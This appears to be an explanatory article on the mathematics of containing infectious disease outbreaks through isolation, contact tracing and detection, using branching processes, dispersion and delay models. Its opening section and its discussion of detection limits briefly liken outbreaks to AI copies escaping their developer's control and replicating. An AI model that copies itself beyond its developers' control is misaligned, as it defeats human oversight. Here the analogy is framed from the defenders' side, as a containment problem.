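# The probability of containing an outbreak by early isolation and contact tracing

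## What containment means and how chance ends an outbreak

An infectious disease usually reaches a new town or country with a handful of infected people. Each may infect others, who infect others in turn. Some of these chains of infection stop after one or two people, and some grow into an epidemic. Health services try to stop them early by isolating the sick and tracing the people they have met. Containment means that every chain started by the first cases ends before there is a large outbreak. Epidemiologists use a branch of probability theory to calculate how likely this is. The same problem arises for AI models that can copy themselves. If a few running copies escaped their developer's control and began to start further copies, defenders would have to find them and shut them down fast enough for the copying to die out.

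The chance of containing an outbreak depends largely on how many people each case infects on average. The basic reproduction number, R0, is this average when nobody is immune and no control measures are in place. The effective reproduction number, R, is the average once isolation, tracing and other measures are at work. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (Overton, Stage and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual aim of intervention as pushing R below 1 and keeping it there, so that each case infects fewer than one other person on average. It cites early estimates of R0 for COVID-19 from 1.4 to 6.47, a range that runs from fairly controllable to nearly uncontrollable. The pace of spread also depends on the generation time, which is the time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes.

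Isolation separates people known or suspected to be ill so that they infect nobody else, while quarantine separates people who have been exposed but have no symptoms yet. How far the two measures lower R depends on the response delay (the time from when a case could be recognised to its isolation), the detection fraction f (the share of cases that are ever found) and the traced fraction ρ (the share of infected contacts that tracers find through the person who infected them). It also depends on the pre-symptomatic share θ, which is the share of all transmission that comes from people without symptoms, including those who never develop any.

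### The branching process

A branching process is a model in which each case independently produces a random number of new cases. The people who arrive infected form generation zero, everyone they infect forms generation one, and so on. If one traveller infects three people, and two of them infect nobody while the third infects four, generation one has three members and generation two has four. The outbreak is over once a generation has no members.

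Mathematically, such a process either dies out or grows without limit. Real populations are finite, but more realistic models still produce two distinct outcomes. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2020), in *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*, simulated a disease with an R0 of 2 in a population of 1,000, starting from one case and with lasting immunity after recovery. Almost every simulated outbreak infected either between 1 and 20 people or between 700 and 860. Because of this gap, it makes sense to speak of a single probability that an outbreak dies out early.

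Calculating that probability requires more than the average R. An R of 2.5 could mean that nearly everybody infects two or three people, or that most infect nobody and a few infect dozens. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, described this variation with the negative binomial distribution, which has since become a common choice. Its two parameters are the mean R and the dispersion k, which determines how unevenly infections are spread over cases. The variance is R + R²/k, so a small k means very uneven spread. As k grows very large, the distribution approaches the Poisson distribution, in which every case has the same expected number of infections and the actual numbers differ only by chance.

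The extinction probability q is the chance that all chains started by one case eventually end. The equation for it follows from a short argument. If the first case infects j people, everything ends only if all j of the new chains end, and because the chains are independent the chance of that is q multiplied by itself j times. Averaging over the possible values of j must give back q. For the negative binomial distribution the average has a closed form:

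q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

The value q = 1 always solves this equation. When R is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the extinction probability. Starting from q = 0 and feeding each result back into the right-hand side shows why. With R = 2.5 and k = 0.16, the first result is 0.64, the chance that the first case infects nobody. The second is 0.74, the chance that the outbreak is over by the second generation. The third is 0.77, and the sequence levels off at 0.79, the smaller solution.

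### Uneven spread and the number of first cases

The table applies the equation to a disease with R = 2.5 and no control of any kind.

| Spread of infections over cases | Cases that infect nobody | All chains end, from 1 case | From 5 cases | From 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases alike (Poisson) | 8% | 0.11 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| k = 1 | 29% | 0.40 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |
| k = 0.16 | 64% | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

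All three rows have the same average, but the chance that transmission from a single arrival dies out ranges from about one in nine to about four in five. The second column explains most of this difference. If a few people cause most of the infections, the majority must cause none, and a chain that reaches only such people in its first steps ends. At k = 0.16, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues' estimate for the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore, only 36% of cases infect anyone. Those who do infect about seven people on average, compared with fewer than three in the Poisson case. Outbreaks that survive their first generations therefore tend to grow faster, and the high extinction probability does not indicate that the disease is mild.

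*Reducing transmission in multiple settings is required to eliminate the risk of major Ebola outbreaks* (Evans, Hart and colleagues, 2025) shows how such unevenness can arise. Its model separates infections from patients in the community, patients in health facilities and unsafe burials, at which mourners wash and touch the body. A patient in the community infects about one person while alive. Four in ten of these patients die and have an unsafe burial, which adds 5.9 infections on average. The overall average is therefore about 3.4 infections per community patient, more than two thirds of them from unsafe burials. The probability of a major outbreak starting from one such patient is 0.410. It would be about 0.7 if every later case also infected 3.4 people on average, with k = 1. The difference is partly due to health facilities, which take in most of the later cases and where each patient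 infects only about 1.1 people. If burials no longer transmit the virus, the probability of a major outbreak falls from 0.410 to 0.066.

More arrivals make extinction less likely, which is the opposite of the effect of unevenness. If the chains from one case die out with probability q, the chains from n independent cases all die out with probability q to the power n, because each case's chains must end separately. At k = 0.16, the probability of extinction is about 80% for one case, 33% for five and 1% for twenty.

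Modellers applied this rule in the first weeks of COVID-19. *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics of Novel Coronavirus* combined it with a k of 0.54 and R0 values of 1.5, 2.2 and 3.7. For an R0 of 2.2, the equation gives a q of about 0.59, so the chains of transmission from five untraced arrivals have a 7% chance of all dying out. *Risk Assessment of Novel Coronavirus COVID-19 Outbreaks Outside China* used a k of 0.64 and treated the number of imported cases as random, because it depended on how well control worked in China and how many people travelled. Both calculations assume that the arrivals are independent. Two infected colleagues who share a flat and a circle of friends are closer to one introduction than to two, so the rule somewhat underestimates the chance that the infection dies out.

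Some evidence from real introductions suggests that the power rule roughly holds. In the autumn of 2020, students moved to universities across the United Kingdom, bringing a different number of infections to each. *SARS-CoV-2 infection in UK university students* compared the expected number of infected arrivals with the share of universities that later had more than 200 cases. The pattern was broadly consistent with the power rule at an extinction probability of 0.958 per introduction (95% confidence interval 0.945 to 0.972). Even with extinction that likely, sixteen introductions give about an even chance of an outbreak. The paper describes this support as cautious, and universities with more infected arrivals may also have differed in other ways.

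### Fading out by chance and coming under control

When R is below 1, an outbreak is certain to die out, whatever the value of k. Twenty cases with R = 0.9 lead on average to 18 cases in the next generation, then to about 16, then to about 15, and the expected number shrinks towards zero. The chance that a generation has any cases cannot exceed this expected number, so it shrinks to zero too. The outbreak can still last a long time and infect many people first. Each initial case leads on average to 1/(1 − R) infections, including itself, which is ten at R = 0.9 and two at R = 0.5. The twenty cases in this example would therefore lead to about 200 infections in all. If a generation takes five days, the generation infected fifty days after the start would still have about seven cases on average.

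An outbreak can therefore end in two ways. In a chance fade-out, R is above 1 the whole time, but the first few people infected happen not to pass the infection on. In a controlled outbreak, measures bring R below 1 and keep it there. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, call these fundamentally different outcomes, although the case counts may look the same. After a fade-out, the next introduction is as likely to spread as the last one was. Suppose a city has had four separate introductions of a disease with R = 2.5 and k = 0.16, and all four died out. The health department may well credit its own work, but all four would die out by chance about 40% of the time even without any intervention.

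For the same reason, a probability of containment means little without the probability that the outbreak would end if nothing were done. If a measure contains 80% of modelled outbreaks that start from one case, and the disease has the SARS-like values in the last row of the table, the measure has achieved almost nothing. Containing 80% of outbreaks that start from twenty cases would be an enormous success.

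In the common intermediate case, measures lower R but not below 1. They still help, especially when the number of cases is neither tiny nor large. Cutting R from 2.5 to 1.5 at k = 0.16 raises the chance of extinction from 0.79 to 0.90 for one case, from 0.32 to 0.59 for five, and from 0.01 to 0.12 for twenty. Strictly speaking, these extinctions are still fade-outs that the measures have made more likely. The power rule also leaves out capacity. Thompson and colleagues point out in their 2026 review that isolation and tracing may work while cases are few but become infeasible once cases exceed what laboratories and tracing teams can handle.

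The probability of extinction also depends on how a measure lowers R. *Modeling scenarios for mitigating outbreaks in congregate settings* assumes that control works about equally on everyone and so leaves k unchanged. Isolation rarely works that way, because it stops most infections from the people health workers find and none from the people they miss. With R = 2.5 and k = 1, a measure that halves the expected number of infections from every case gives an R of 1.25 and an extinction probability of 0.8. Perfect isolation of a random half of all cases, before they infect anyone, gives the same R but an extinction probability of 0.9. Extinction is more likely under the second measure because it makes spread more uneven.

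### Three definitions of "under control"

So far success has meant that the chains end, but governments do not always aim for this. Thompson and colleagues set out three definitions of "under control" that might suit different situations:

- Local elimination: public health measures can bring transmission within a defined area to nothing. This was the aim in Ebola outbreaks in sub-Saharan Africa, and in the COVID-19 policies of Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and China.
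- Prevention of epidemic growth: measures can hold R below 1. The British government chose this for mpox in 2022–2023, because it judged elimination impossible in the time it had.
- Manageable impact: measures can keep the number of new severe cases below a set threshold. Many countries had this in mind when they locked down to protect their hospitals from COVID-19.

The first of these is closest to containment, but elimination can also follow a very large outbreak. Thompson and colleagues therefore mention stricter versions, in which elimination counts only if infections, deaths or the length of the outbreak stay below a limit.

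The probability of containment can range from 0 to 1 depending on the definition. The earlier example was a disease with an R0 of 2 in a population of 1,000, with one first case and no intervention. If containment means that the chains of transmission end, its probability is 0.5, due entirely to luck. If it means that the outbreak is kept from growing, the outbreak would not count as contained, because R starts at 2 and falls below 1 only because so many people have caught the disease and become immune. If it means staying within the capacity of a hospital with 250 beds, every introduction would count as manageable, even though half would infect most of the population. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe found the probability of 250 or more simultaneous infections to be zero, since even a full epidemic of this disease has only about 150 people infected at its peak.

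The plague in the English village of Eyam in 1665–1666 shows how much the judgment of an outbreak can depend on which of these standards is used. Most reports give 250 to 260 deaths among some 350 inhabitants, although the population size is uncertain. Models fitted to the records suggest that no more than about 30 people were ever infected at the same time. The outbreak was a catastrophe by total infections or duration, but it might have passed as moderate by the number of people ill at once. The first Ebola outbreak of 2018 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 53 cases and drew praise for how quickly it ended.

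When R is well above 1 and the population is large, many reasonable thresholds give nearly the same probability, because outbreaks end up either very small or very large. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe show that this agreement breaks down when R is close to 1. Successful control pushes R into that range. Estimates from real data also depend on the threshold. When *SARS-CoV-2 infection in UK university students* counted only universities with more than 400 cases as having an outbreak, the fitted extinction probability rose from 0.958 to 0.979. That increase doubles the number of introductions needed for an even chance of an outbreak, from about 16 to about 33.

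Even the strictest standard needs a time cut-off, because nobody can observe that the last chain of transmission has ended. For Ebola, the World Health Organization recommends waiting 42 days after the recovery or burial of the last reported case, twice the longest incubation period, before declaring an outbreak over. *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data* notes that the risk remaining after such a fixed wait varies between outbreaks, depending on factors such as the share of cases that go unreported. Simulations also use cut-offs. In their 2020 model of COVID-19, Hellewell and colleagues counted an outbreak as controlled if no new infections occurred between 12 and 16 weeks after the first cases.

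## The delay between infection and isolation

Isolation prevents only the infections that a person would have caused after it began. Suppose that someone catches a disease, develops symptoms on day 5 and is infectious from day 3 to day 13. Without isolation, they infect an average of 0.25 people a day, or 2.5 in all. If they isolate as soon as they feel ill, they have already infected 0.5 people, and perfect isolation prevents the other 2 infections. If they wait until day 9, it prevents only 1, and if they wait until day 13 or later, it prevents none.

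How much isolation can achieve depends on when infected people transmit the disease and when somebody can tell that they are ill. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, combined the two in a single condition for controlling an outbreak. They wanted to know whether the simple measures that ended the 2003 SARS epidemic would also work against other diseases.

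### The pre-symptomatic share

Two curves describe an infection in their model. β(τ) is a person's infectiousness τ days after catching the disease, and the area under this curve is R0. S(τ) is the probability that the person has no symptoms yet. It starts at 1 and falls as people become ill, and if some never develop symptoms it levels off at their share. The product of the two curves is the infectiousness of people without symptoms. The area under the product, divided by R0, is the pre-symptomatic share:

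θ = ∫ β(τ) S(τ) dτ / ∫ β(τ) dτ

In the example above, θ is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2.

Isolation at the first symptoms does nothing about the R0 × θ infections that each case has already caused. It prevents a proportion ε of the other R0 × (1 − θ), where ε is the efficacy of isolation. An efficacy of 0.75 can mean that health workers isolate three quarters of patients completely, or that they isolate everyone and cut each patient's infectiousness by three quarters. Either way, the reproduction number under isolation is

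R_I = R0[1 − ε(1 − θ)]

With perfect isolation (ε = 1), this is R0 × θ, which is below 1 only if θ is below 1/R0. Isolating people with symptoms can therefore end an outbreak alone only if each case infects, on average, fewer than one other person before falling ill. Fraser and colleagues describe this as a biological upper bound, because it holds however many isolation beds and health workers there are. If θ is above the bound, control also requires other measures, such as contact tracing and quarantine.

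### From SARS to COVID-19

SARS had a low θ because patients became most infectious late in the illness. Symptoms began 4.25 days after infection on average, and viral shedding peaked five to ten days after that. Fraser and colleagues used the earliest peak in this range, which gave the largest θ the data allowed, and still estimated it at less than 11%. Viral shedding is an imperfect guide to infectiousness, but investigations of SARS clusters had also not confirmed any transmission from people without symptoms.

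An R0 of 3 is the midpoint of the 2 to 4 range given for Hong Kong. With a θ of 0.11, perfect isolation lowers R to 0.33. At 75% efficacy, R is about 1.0, so health services could miss almost a quarter of patients and still stop the epidemic from growing. The table compares these figures with those for two other diseases.

| Disease | R0 | θ | 1/R0 | R with perfect isolation | R at 90% efficacy | R at 75% efficacy |
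|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 3 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Smallpox, lowest R0 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Smallpox, highest R0 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| COVID-19 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

For smallpox, Fraser and colleagues took an R0 between 4 and 10 and a θ between 0 and 20% from an analysis of an outbreak in Nigeria. The table uses 20% for θ. They concluded that isolation that was 90% effective would not guarantee control, but that combining isolation with effective contact tracing would succeed even at the highest R0. The estimate of θ counts the rash as the first symptom. Fever comes earlier, and in a known outbreak most people might well stay at home once they had a fever, which would make θ smaller.

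For pandemic influenza, their range for θ is 30% to 50%, so perfect isolation can contain an outbreak only if R0 is below a limit of between 2 and 3.3. Their estimate of R0 was very uncertain. Its upper limit of 21 comes from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school, and they give no lower limit. They were also pessimistic because influenza leaves little time to isolate people. People fall ill about two days after infection and are infectious for only three or four days, so even staying at work until the evening after starting to feel unwell is a significant delay. HIV is an extreme case, with a θ above 80%, because most transmission happens years before the symptoms of AIDS.

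COVID-19 has a lower R0 than SARS in the table, but perfect isolation at the first symptoms still leaves its R at 1.1. The θ of 0.45 is only illustrative. In *Impact of delays on effectiveness of contact tracing strategies for COVID-19*, Kretzschmar, Rozhnova and colleagues (2020) assumed that about 40% of transmission occurs before symptoms, and that 20% of infected people never develop symptoms but are just as infectious as the rest. Depending on how the 40% counts transmission from this group, θ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and R under perfect isolation is between 1.0 and 1.5, which puts COVID-19 on or above the bound.

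Contact tracers can estimate θ by recording how many infectors had no symptoms when they passed the disease on. They need to do this early in an outbreak because, as Thompson and colleagues note, the measured share can rise when isolation is working. With the values for COVID-19 in the table, each case causes 1.125 infections before symptoms and 1.375 afterwards. If isolation prevents 80% of the later infections, each case causes only 0.275 of them, and the measured share rises from 45% to 80% although the disease has not changed. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* suggests that something like this happened early in the pandemic, when patients were reaching hospital sooner. Estimating θ during a response can therefore make a disease look harder to contain than it is.

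### A delay works like a higher θ

So far, we have assumed that isolation begins with the first symptom. In practice it comes later, and Fraser and colleagues show that their formula can account for this by replacing S(τ) with the probability that a person is not yet in isolation τ days after infection. This probability depends on both the time from infection to symptoms and the time from symptoms to isolation. θ then becomes the share of transmission that happens before isolation. Since people enter isolation only after their symptoms begin, the new probability is never lower than S(τ), and a delay can only increase θ. *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing* takes the same approach, weighting infectiousness by the probability that the person is still undiagnosed.

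The next table applies this to the imaginary disease from the start of this section, assuming everyone isolates the same number of days after falling ill. The last column uses the equation for the extinction probability with k = 0.16.

| Response delay | θ | R | Probability that all chains from 20 cases end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 days | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1, but possibly after a very long time |
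| 3 days | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.30 |
| 4 days | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 6 days | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.03 |
| No isolation | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.01 |

Each day of delay raises R by the same amount, but the probability of containment stays at 1 for the first two days and then falls most of the way to 0 over the next two. The drop is steep because containment requires all twenty separate chains of transmission to end. In one scenario of Hellewell and colleagues' COVID-19 simulation, the probability of containment was 89% with a short delay and 31% with a long one.

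The amount of transmission added by each day of delay differs between diseases, because infectiousness changes over the course of an infection. Late in the SARS epidemic, patients in Hong Kong still waited two days or more before entering hospital, but they were not yet at their most infectious, so the delay added relatively little transmission. With COVID-19, the days around the first symptoms are among the most infectious.

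### The steps of the delay

Kretzschmar and colleagues identify five moments in the course of a case: infection, the start of infectiousness, the first symptoms, the positive test result, and the quarantine of the person's contacts. Biology determines the time between the first three. Health services can shorten the testing delay, from symptoms to a positive result, and the tracing delay, from the result to the quarantine of contacts. In the model, people are isolated as soon as they test positive and infect no one while isolated.

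Belgium measured several of these steps between September 2020 and December 2021. *Key performance indicators of COVID-19 contact tracing in Belgium* reports that people with symptoms took a test 2.3 days after falling ill on average and had a positive result after 2.9 days. One in ten waited more than six days for the result. The tracing centre took another 1.3 days on average to call them, and it could warn their contacts only after that call. Transport and laboratory work took little more than half a day on average. Most of the wait came before the test, when people had to decide that they were ill enough for one and find somewhere to get it.

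Kretzschmar and colleagues calculated how much such delays reduce the benefit of isolation and contact tracing. The table gives the percentage of onward transmission that health services prevent for each case they diagnose. The two right-hand columns assume that tracers find 80% of infected contacts.

| Testing delay | Isolation only | Isolation, and tracing that takes 3 days | Isolation, and immediate tracing |
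|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 50.4% | 62.4% | 79.9% |
| 1 day | 35.7% | 47.3% | 68.5% |
| 2 days | 23.4% | 33.0% | 55.4% |
| 3 days | 14.2% | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| 4 days | 7.8% | 11.9% | 29.1% |
| 7 days | 0.5% | 0.7% | 4.9% |

Testing delay matters more than tracing delay. A health service that takes three days to test and three days to trace contacts prevents 21% of transmission. It could raise that to about 42% by making tracing immediate, or to about 62% by making testing immediate. Faster testing brings forward both the patient's isolation and the search for contacts, whereas faster tracing helps only with the contacts.

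Belgium's average testing delay corresponds roughly to the row for three days, where isolation alone prevents only 14% of transmission. The true figure was probably higher, because some people got their results much sooner than average and the first days of delay reduce the benefit of isolation the most. Many people may also have stayed at home while they waited for a result.

Kretzschmar and colleagues modelled an epidemic with an R0 of 2.5 in which physical distancing had already reduced R to 1.2. If 80% of people with symptoms get tested and isolate within a day, R falls to about 1.0. Adding immediate tracing of 80% of contacts, with no testing delay, lowers it to 0.8. If the testing delay is three days or more, R stays above 1 even if tracers find every contact immediately. The best realistic scenario reduces R by about 30%, which is enough to contain the epidemic only because distancing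 had already brought R close to 1. Without distancing, the same reduction would lower R from 2.5 to about 1.75.

The paper also compares phone apps with conventional tracing. Even if only 20% of people use the app, it reduces R by 17.6%, against 2.5% for conventional tracing. But the comparison assumes app users have no testing delay, while everyone else waits four days. A warning can reach a contact only if both people have the app, so at 20% use it would find only about 4% of contacts. Much of the app's advantage must therefore come from faster testing, which a health service could also offer without an app.

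Other models also suggest that delays in the last step, warning contacts, make tracing less effective. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* reviewed 18 modelling studies and found that prompt and thorough tracing could stop the disease, while slower tracing could only slow it. *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions* reports that tracing within three days may still be effective, and cites a model in which tracing more contacts brings very little benefit once the average tracing time exceeds six days.

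In September 2020, an error in England kept 15,861 case records from reaching the contact-tracing system, which delayed the tracing of those cases. This gave researchers a rare chance to study the effects of delay outside a model. In *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023) found that the contacts of these cases were slightly more likely to go to hospital (odds ratio 1.1, 95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.2), but found no effect on deaths. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing to Reduce Transmission of Infectious Diseases* summarises a study of the same error by Fetzer and colleagues, which linked the delay to more infections and deaths. Late warnings plausibly cause harm, but the size of that harm is uncertain.

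### Strength and speed

The condition θ < 1/R0 assumes immediate isolation, so it can't be used to work out how many days a response may take. With any delay, the generation time becomes important. *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention* (Dushoff and Park, 2021) distinguishes an epidemic's strength, R, from its speed, the rate at which case numbers grow. Two diseases with the same R can have very different growth rates.

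Fraser and colleagues give an approximate doubling time for the number of cases:

doubling time ≈ ln 2 × generation time / (R0 − 1)

With a generation time of five days and an R0 of 2.5, values often used for COVID-19, cases double every 2.3 days if generation times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long ones. If every generation took exactly five days, the doubling time would be 3.8 days. Dushoff and Park assume a doubling time of three days for COVID-19 before any intervention.

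Ebola spreads much more slowly. A generation time of 15 days and an R0 of 1.8 give a doubling time of about 13 days. Dushoff and Park use an Ebola-like example with a mean generation time of 16.2 days and an R of 1.5. For these values, the formula gives a doubling time of 22 days, and the exact growth rate gives 26. If health services start to respond a week late, COVID-19 cases will have multiplied by about five at a doubling time of three days, while Ebola cases will have grown by 20% to 45%, depending on which of these doubling times is right.

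An epidemic's speed also determines how fast isolation has to be. Suppose health workers find and isolate infected people at a constant daily rate, regardless of how long ago they caught the disease. Dushoff and Park show that the epidemic stops growing when this rate equals the rate at which it would grow without isolation. For their Ebola-like example, that means isolating about 2.6% of the infected people still in the community each day. For COVID-19 with a doubling time of three days, the figure is about 21% a day, including people who have no symptoms yet.

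Fraser and colleagues vary θ while keeping R0 fixed, so more pre-symptomatic transmission always makes control harder. But early in an epidemic, the growth of case numbers is often easier to observe than R. If more transmission happens early in each infection, generations are shorter, and a lower R is enough to explain the same growth. A lockdown that reduces everyone's contacts equally can then control the epidemic with a smaller reduction. Isolation also benefits from the lower R, but the higher θ makes it less effective, so evidence of pre-symptomatic transmission is not always as bad for control as it looks. Longer generations imply a higher R at the same growth rate. In simulations of new COVID-19 variants, *The importance of the generation interval in investigating dynamics and control* found that the same proportional cut in transmission could fail against a variant with longer generations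 for this reason.

### Why R and the growth rate are not enough

Parag argues in *How to measure the controllability of an infectious disease?* that R and the growth rate together measure how hard an outbreak is to control only if interventions reduce all infections by the same proportion and take effect without delay. Real interventions take effect late and change the timing of transmission. Isolation, for example, shortens the average generation time because the remaining infections are those that happen before a case is isolated.

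Parag borrows two quantities from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping systems such as aircraft stable. The gain margin is the factor by which infections could increase before a controlled epidemic started to grow again. The delay margin is the additional delay that would have the same effect. If measures act proportionally and immediately, the gain margin is 1/R, no delay can make a controlled epidemic grow again, and R is a sufficient measure. Parag also arrives at the threshold of Fraser and colleagues under similarly simple conditions.

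Two epidemics with the same R can be very different. In one example, the disease has an R0 of 4 and infected travellers keep arriving at a constant rate. Two versions of the control measures both reduce R to 0.5 and lead to similar long-run growth rates. Under the first, infections could double before control failed, and a delay would not matter, which is how an R of 0.5 is usually interpreted. The second shortens the generation time to roughly two days, and case numbers swing up and down. For one of the diseases that Parag simulated, the delay margin (the longest delay before control fails) is then only about 4.2 days, and measures that come 3.5 days late bring the epidemic close to growing out of control.

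Reporting delays have a comparable effect. For a disease with an R0 of 2, Parag modelled measures strong enough that infections could have doubled without the epidemic growing again. These measures no longer controlled the epidemic when infections took an average of four days or more to become visible. The calculation also applies to the time before symptoms appear, so a delay in symptoms does similar harm to a delay in testing.

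These examples show that R can mislead, but not how often it does in practice. Parag ignores chance, which matters a great deal when cases are few, and acknowledges that nobody yet has the data to describe realistically how control measures change the timing of transmission. Quarteroni, an outside expert quoted in a news article about the work (Parlangeli, 2024), thinks the approach could be crucial for comparing control measures during outbreaks but would like to see it validated on a real epidemic. Thompson and colleagues still regard R0 and θ as a useful rule of thumb, but recommend also estimating what share of cases and contacts health services reach, how quickly they isolate the cases and quarantine the contacts, and how quickly they would need to.

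## The share of cases that are detected

Faster isolation helps only with the cases that health services find. A person who never sees a doctor, or whose test wrongly comes back negative, can go on infecting others however quick the response is. Missed cases also delay detection of the outbreak and later make it hard to tell whether it is over.

### How large an outbreak is when somebody notices it

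Suppose that doctors recognise each case of a new disease with probability d, independently of the others. They recognise the first case with probability d, miss it and recognise the second with probability (1 − d)d, and so on. On average, the first case they recognise is number 1/d. If d is 0.1, that is the tenth case, but in about half of outbreaks they recognise one of the first seven, and in about 5% of outbreaks they miss at least the first 28.

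By the same reasoning, the chance that doctors notice an outbreak of s cases at all is 1 − (1 − d)^s. *Evaluating Hospital-Based Surveillance for Outbreak Detection in Bangladesh* uses this formula to find the smallest outbreak that a hospital would detect with a probability of at least 90%, which is 22 cases when d is 0.1. Many introductions die out undetected well before reaching that size.

Recognising a case also takes time, and the disease keeps spreading while the patient falls ill and waits for a diagnosis. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, derived an approximate formula that includes this delay:

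cases at detection ≈ N × R0^g / d

Here N is the number of recognised cases needed to raise the alarm, and g is the delay from infection to detection, measured in generations. With N = 1, d = 0.1 and R0 = 2.5, the outbreak has 10 cases with no delay, 25 with a delay of one generation and about 62 with a delay of two.

A late start lowers the chance of containment because more chains of transmission have to end. If control measures begin at detection and lower R to 1.5, and k is 0.16, the chains from one case die out with probability 0.90. When each generation is 2.5 times as large as the one before, about 60% of all cases so far are in the newest generation and have not yet infected anyone. An outbreak detected at 10 cases has 6 such people, and the probability that all their chains end is 0.53. At 25 cases there are 15 such people and the probability is 0.20. At 62 cases there are 37, and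 it is 0.02.

*An imperfect tool* (Davis, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) found a similar effect in a simulation of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom. If contact tracing reached 80% of contacts from the start, five initial cases led to a large outbreak (2,000 cases or more) 15.5% of the time at an R of 1.5. In a second scenario, nobody reported symptoms, and the outbreak was detected only when a patient was in hospital. Only 6% of infected people needed hospital care, so a typical cluster had grown from 5 cases to 18 by then. Starting the same tracing at that point left a 30.1% risk of a large outbreak. For a superspreading event that infected 100 people, the typical size at detection was 249 cases and the risk was 78%.

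The Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus is an example of late detection, because laboratories could recognise it only by sequencing its genome. Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2021), in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, assumed that British testing found a quarter of infections and that laboratories sequenced 4.2% of those, which makes d about 0.01. By the simple rule, the first sequenced case should be about the 95th. In their simulations, the cluster was larger when the first sample was taken, with an average of 159 cases, because sampling came a week after infection on average. Liu and colleagues' formula gives almost exactly the same average. In one simulation in twenty, the cluster had more than about 476 cases when the first sample was taken.

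Czuppon and colleagues estimated that Alpha had been spreading for about 46 days by then. Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues (2024), in *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence*, later lowered the estimate to about 30 days, using more samples and a higher R of 1.9.

Liu and colleagues estimate that about 3,400 people in Wuhan had caught COVID-19 by the time the outbreak was detected. In their model, routinely testing hospital emergency patients with severe infections for dangerous families of viruses would have found the new virus at about 2,300 cases, only three days earlier. Few infected people become ill enough to go to hospital, and those who do arrive after the infection has spread through further generations of cases. Testing the city's wastewater would not have found the virus until about 4,600 cases, although this method works better in smaller communities. Hospital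 testing is more useful for a disease such as Ebola, because a much larger share of infected people go to hospital.

### Surveillance of imported COVID-19 cases

When COVID-19 began to spread abroad, Thompson (2020), in *Novel Coronavirus Outbreak in Wuhan, China, 2020*, calculated the risk that a single infected traveller would start sustained transmission. He used the time from first symptoms to hospital in 47 early patients as the infectious period, and assumed that people with COVID-19 infected others at the same daily rate as SARS patients. The risk was 0.41, but it fell to 0.012 if intense surveillance halved the average time to hospital.

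Halving the time had such a large effect because it reduced R to below 1. In this model, the risk is 1 − 1/R when R is above 1, and zero otherwise. A risk of 0.41 corresponds to an R of about 1.7, which halving the time reduces to about 0.85. The remaining risk of 0.012 comes from uncertainty about the average time to hospital, since R might still have been above 1 if patients had waited longer than the data suggested. For ten travellers, the risk at the halved time was 0.12, but the credible interval ran from 0 to 0.65.

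"Surveillance" in this calculation means how quickly patients reach hospital. Thompson assumed that every patient eventually does, and that nobody infects anyone before symptoms begin. He noted reports that the second assumption might be wrong. It was, so getting patients to hospital sooner would have prevented much less transmission than he calculated. The first assumption matters just as much, because some infected people never go to hospital.

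### The limit on undetected cases

Suppose that health workers find a share f of all cases and isolate each of them before they infect anyone. The remaining cases infect R0 people each, as they would without any response, and tracers never find them. With an efficacy of f and no transmission before isolation, Fraser and colleagues' formula becomes

R = (1 − f)R0

Once R0(1 − f) reaches 1, where f is the share of cases detected, isolating cases faster cannot make case numbers shrink, because the calculation already assumes that detected cases are isolated immediately. Reliable containment therefore requires f to be above 1 − 1/R0, which is 60% for an R0 of 2.5 and 80% for an R0 of 5. The same limit applies when defenders never find some of the escaped copies of an AI.

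In practice people infect others before they isolate, so f has to be higher. The table shows the share of cases health workers must find, depending on how much of a detected person's transmission happens before isolation.

| R0 | None before isolation | 20% before isolation | 40% before isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 42% | 56% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% | Impossible |

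The later cases are isolated, the fewer a health service can miss and still contain an outbreak. At an R0 of 2.5, it can miss a quarter of cases if 20% of transmission happens before isolation, but none if 40% does.

An outbreak may still die out by chance when detection is below the limit. With 20 initial cases, an R0 of 2.5, a k of 0.16 and immediate isolation, the probability of containment is about 1% if health workers find no cases, 29% if they find 40% of them, 55% if they find 50% and 100% if they find 60%. Finding a few more cases raises this probability most when detection is already close to the limit.

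The calculation assumes that undetected people are as infectious as everyone else. If they infect only a times as many people as detected cases would without isolation, the condition becomes

f/(1 − f) > a(R0 − 1)

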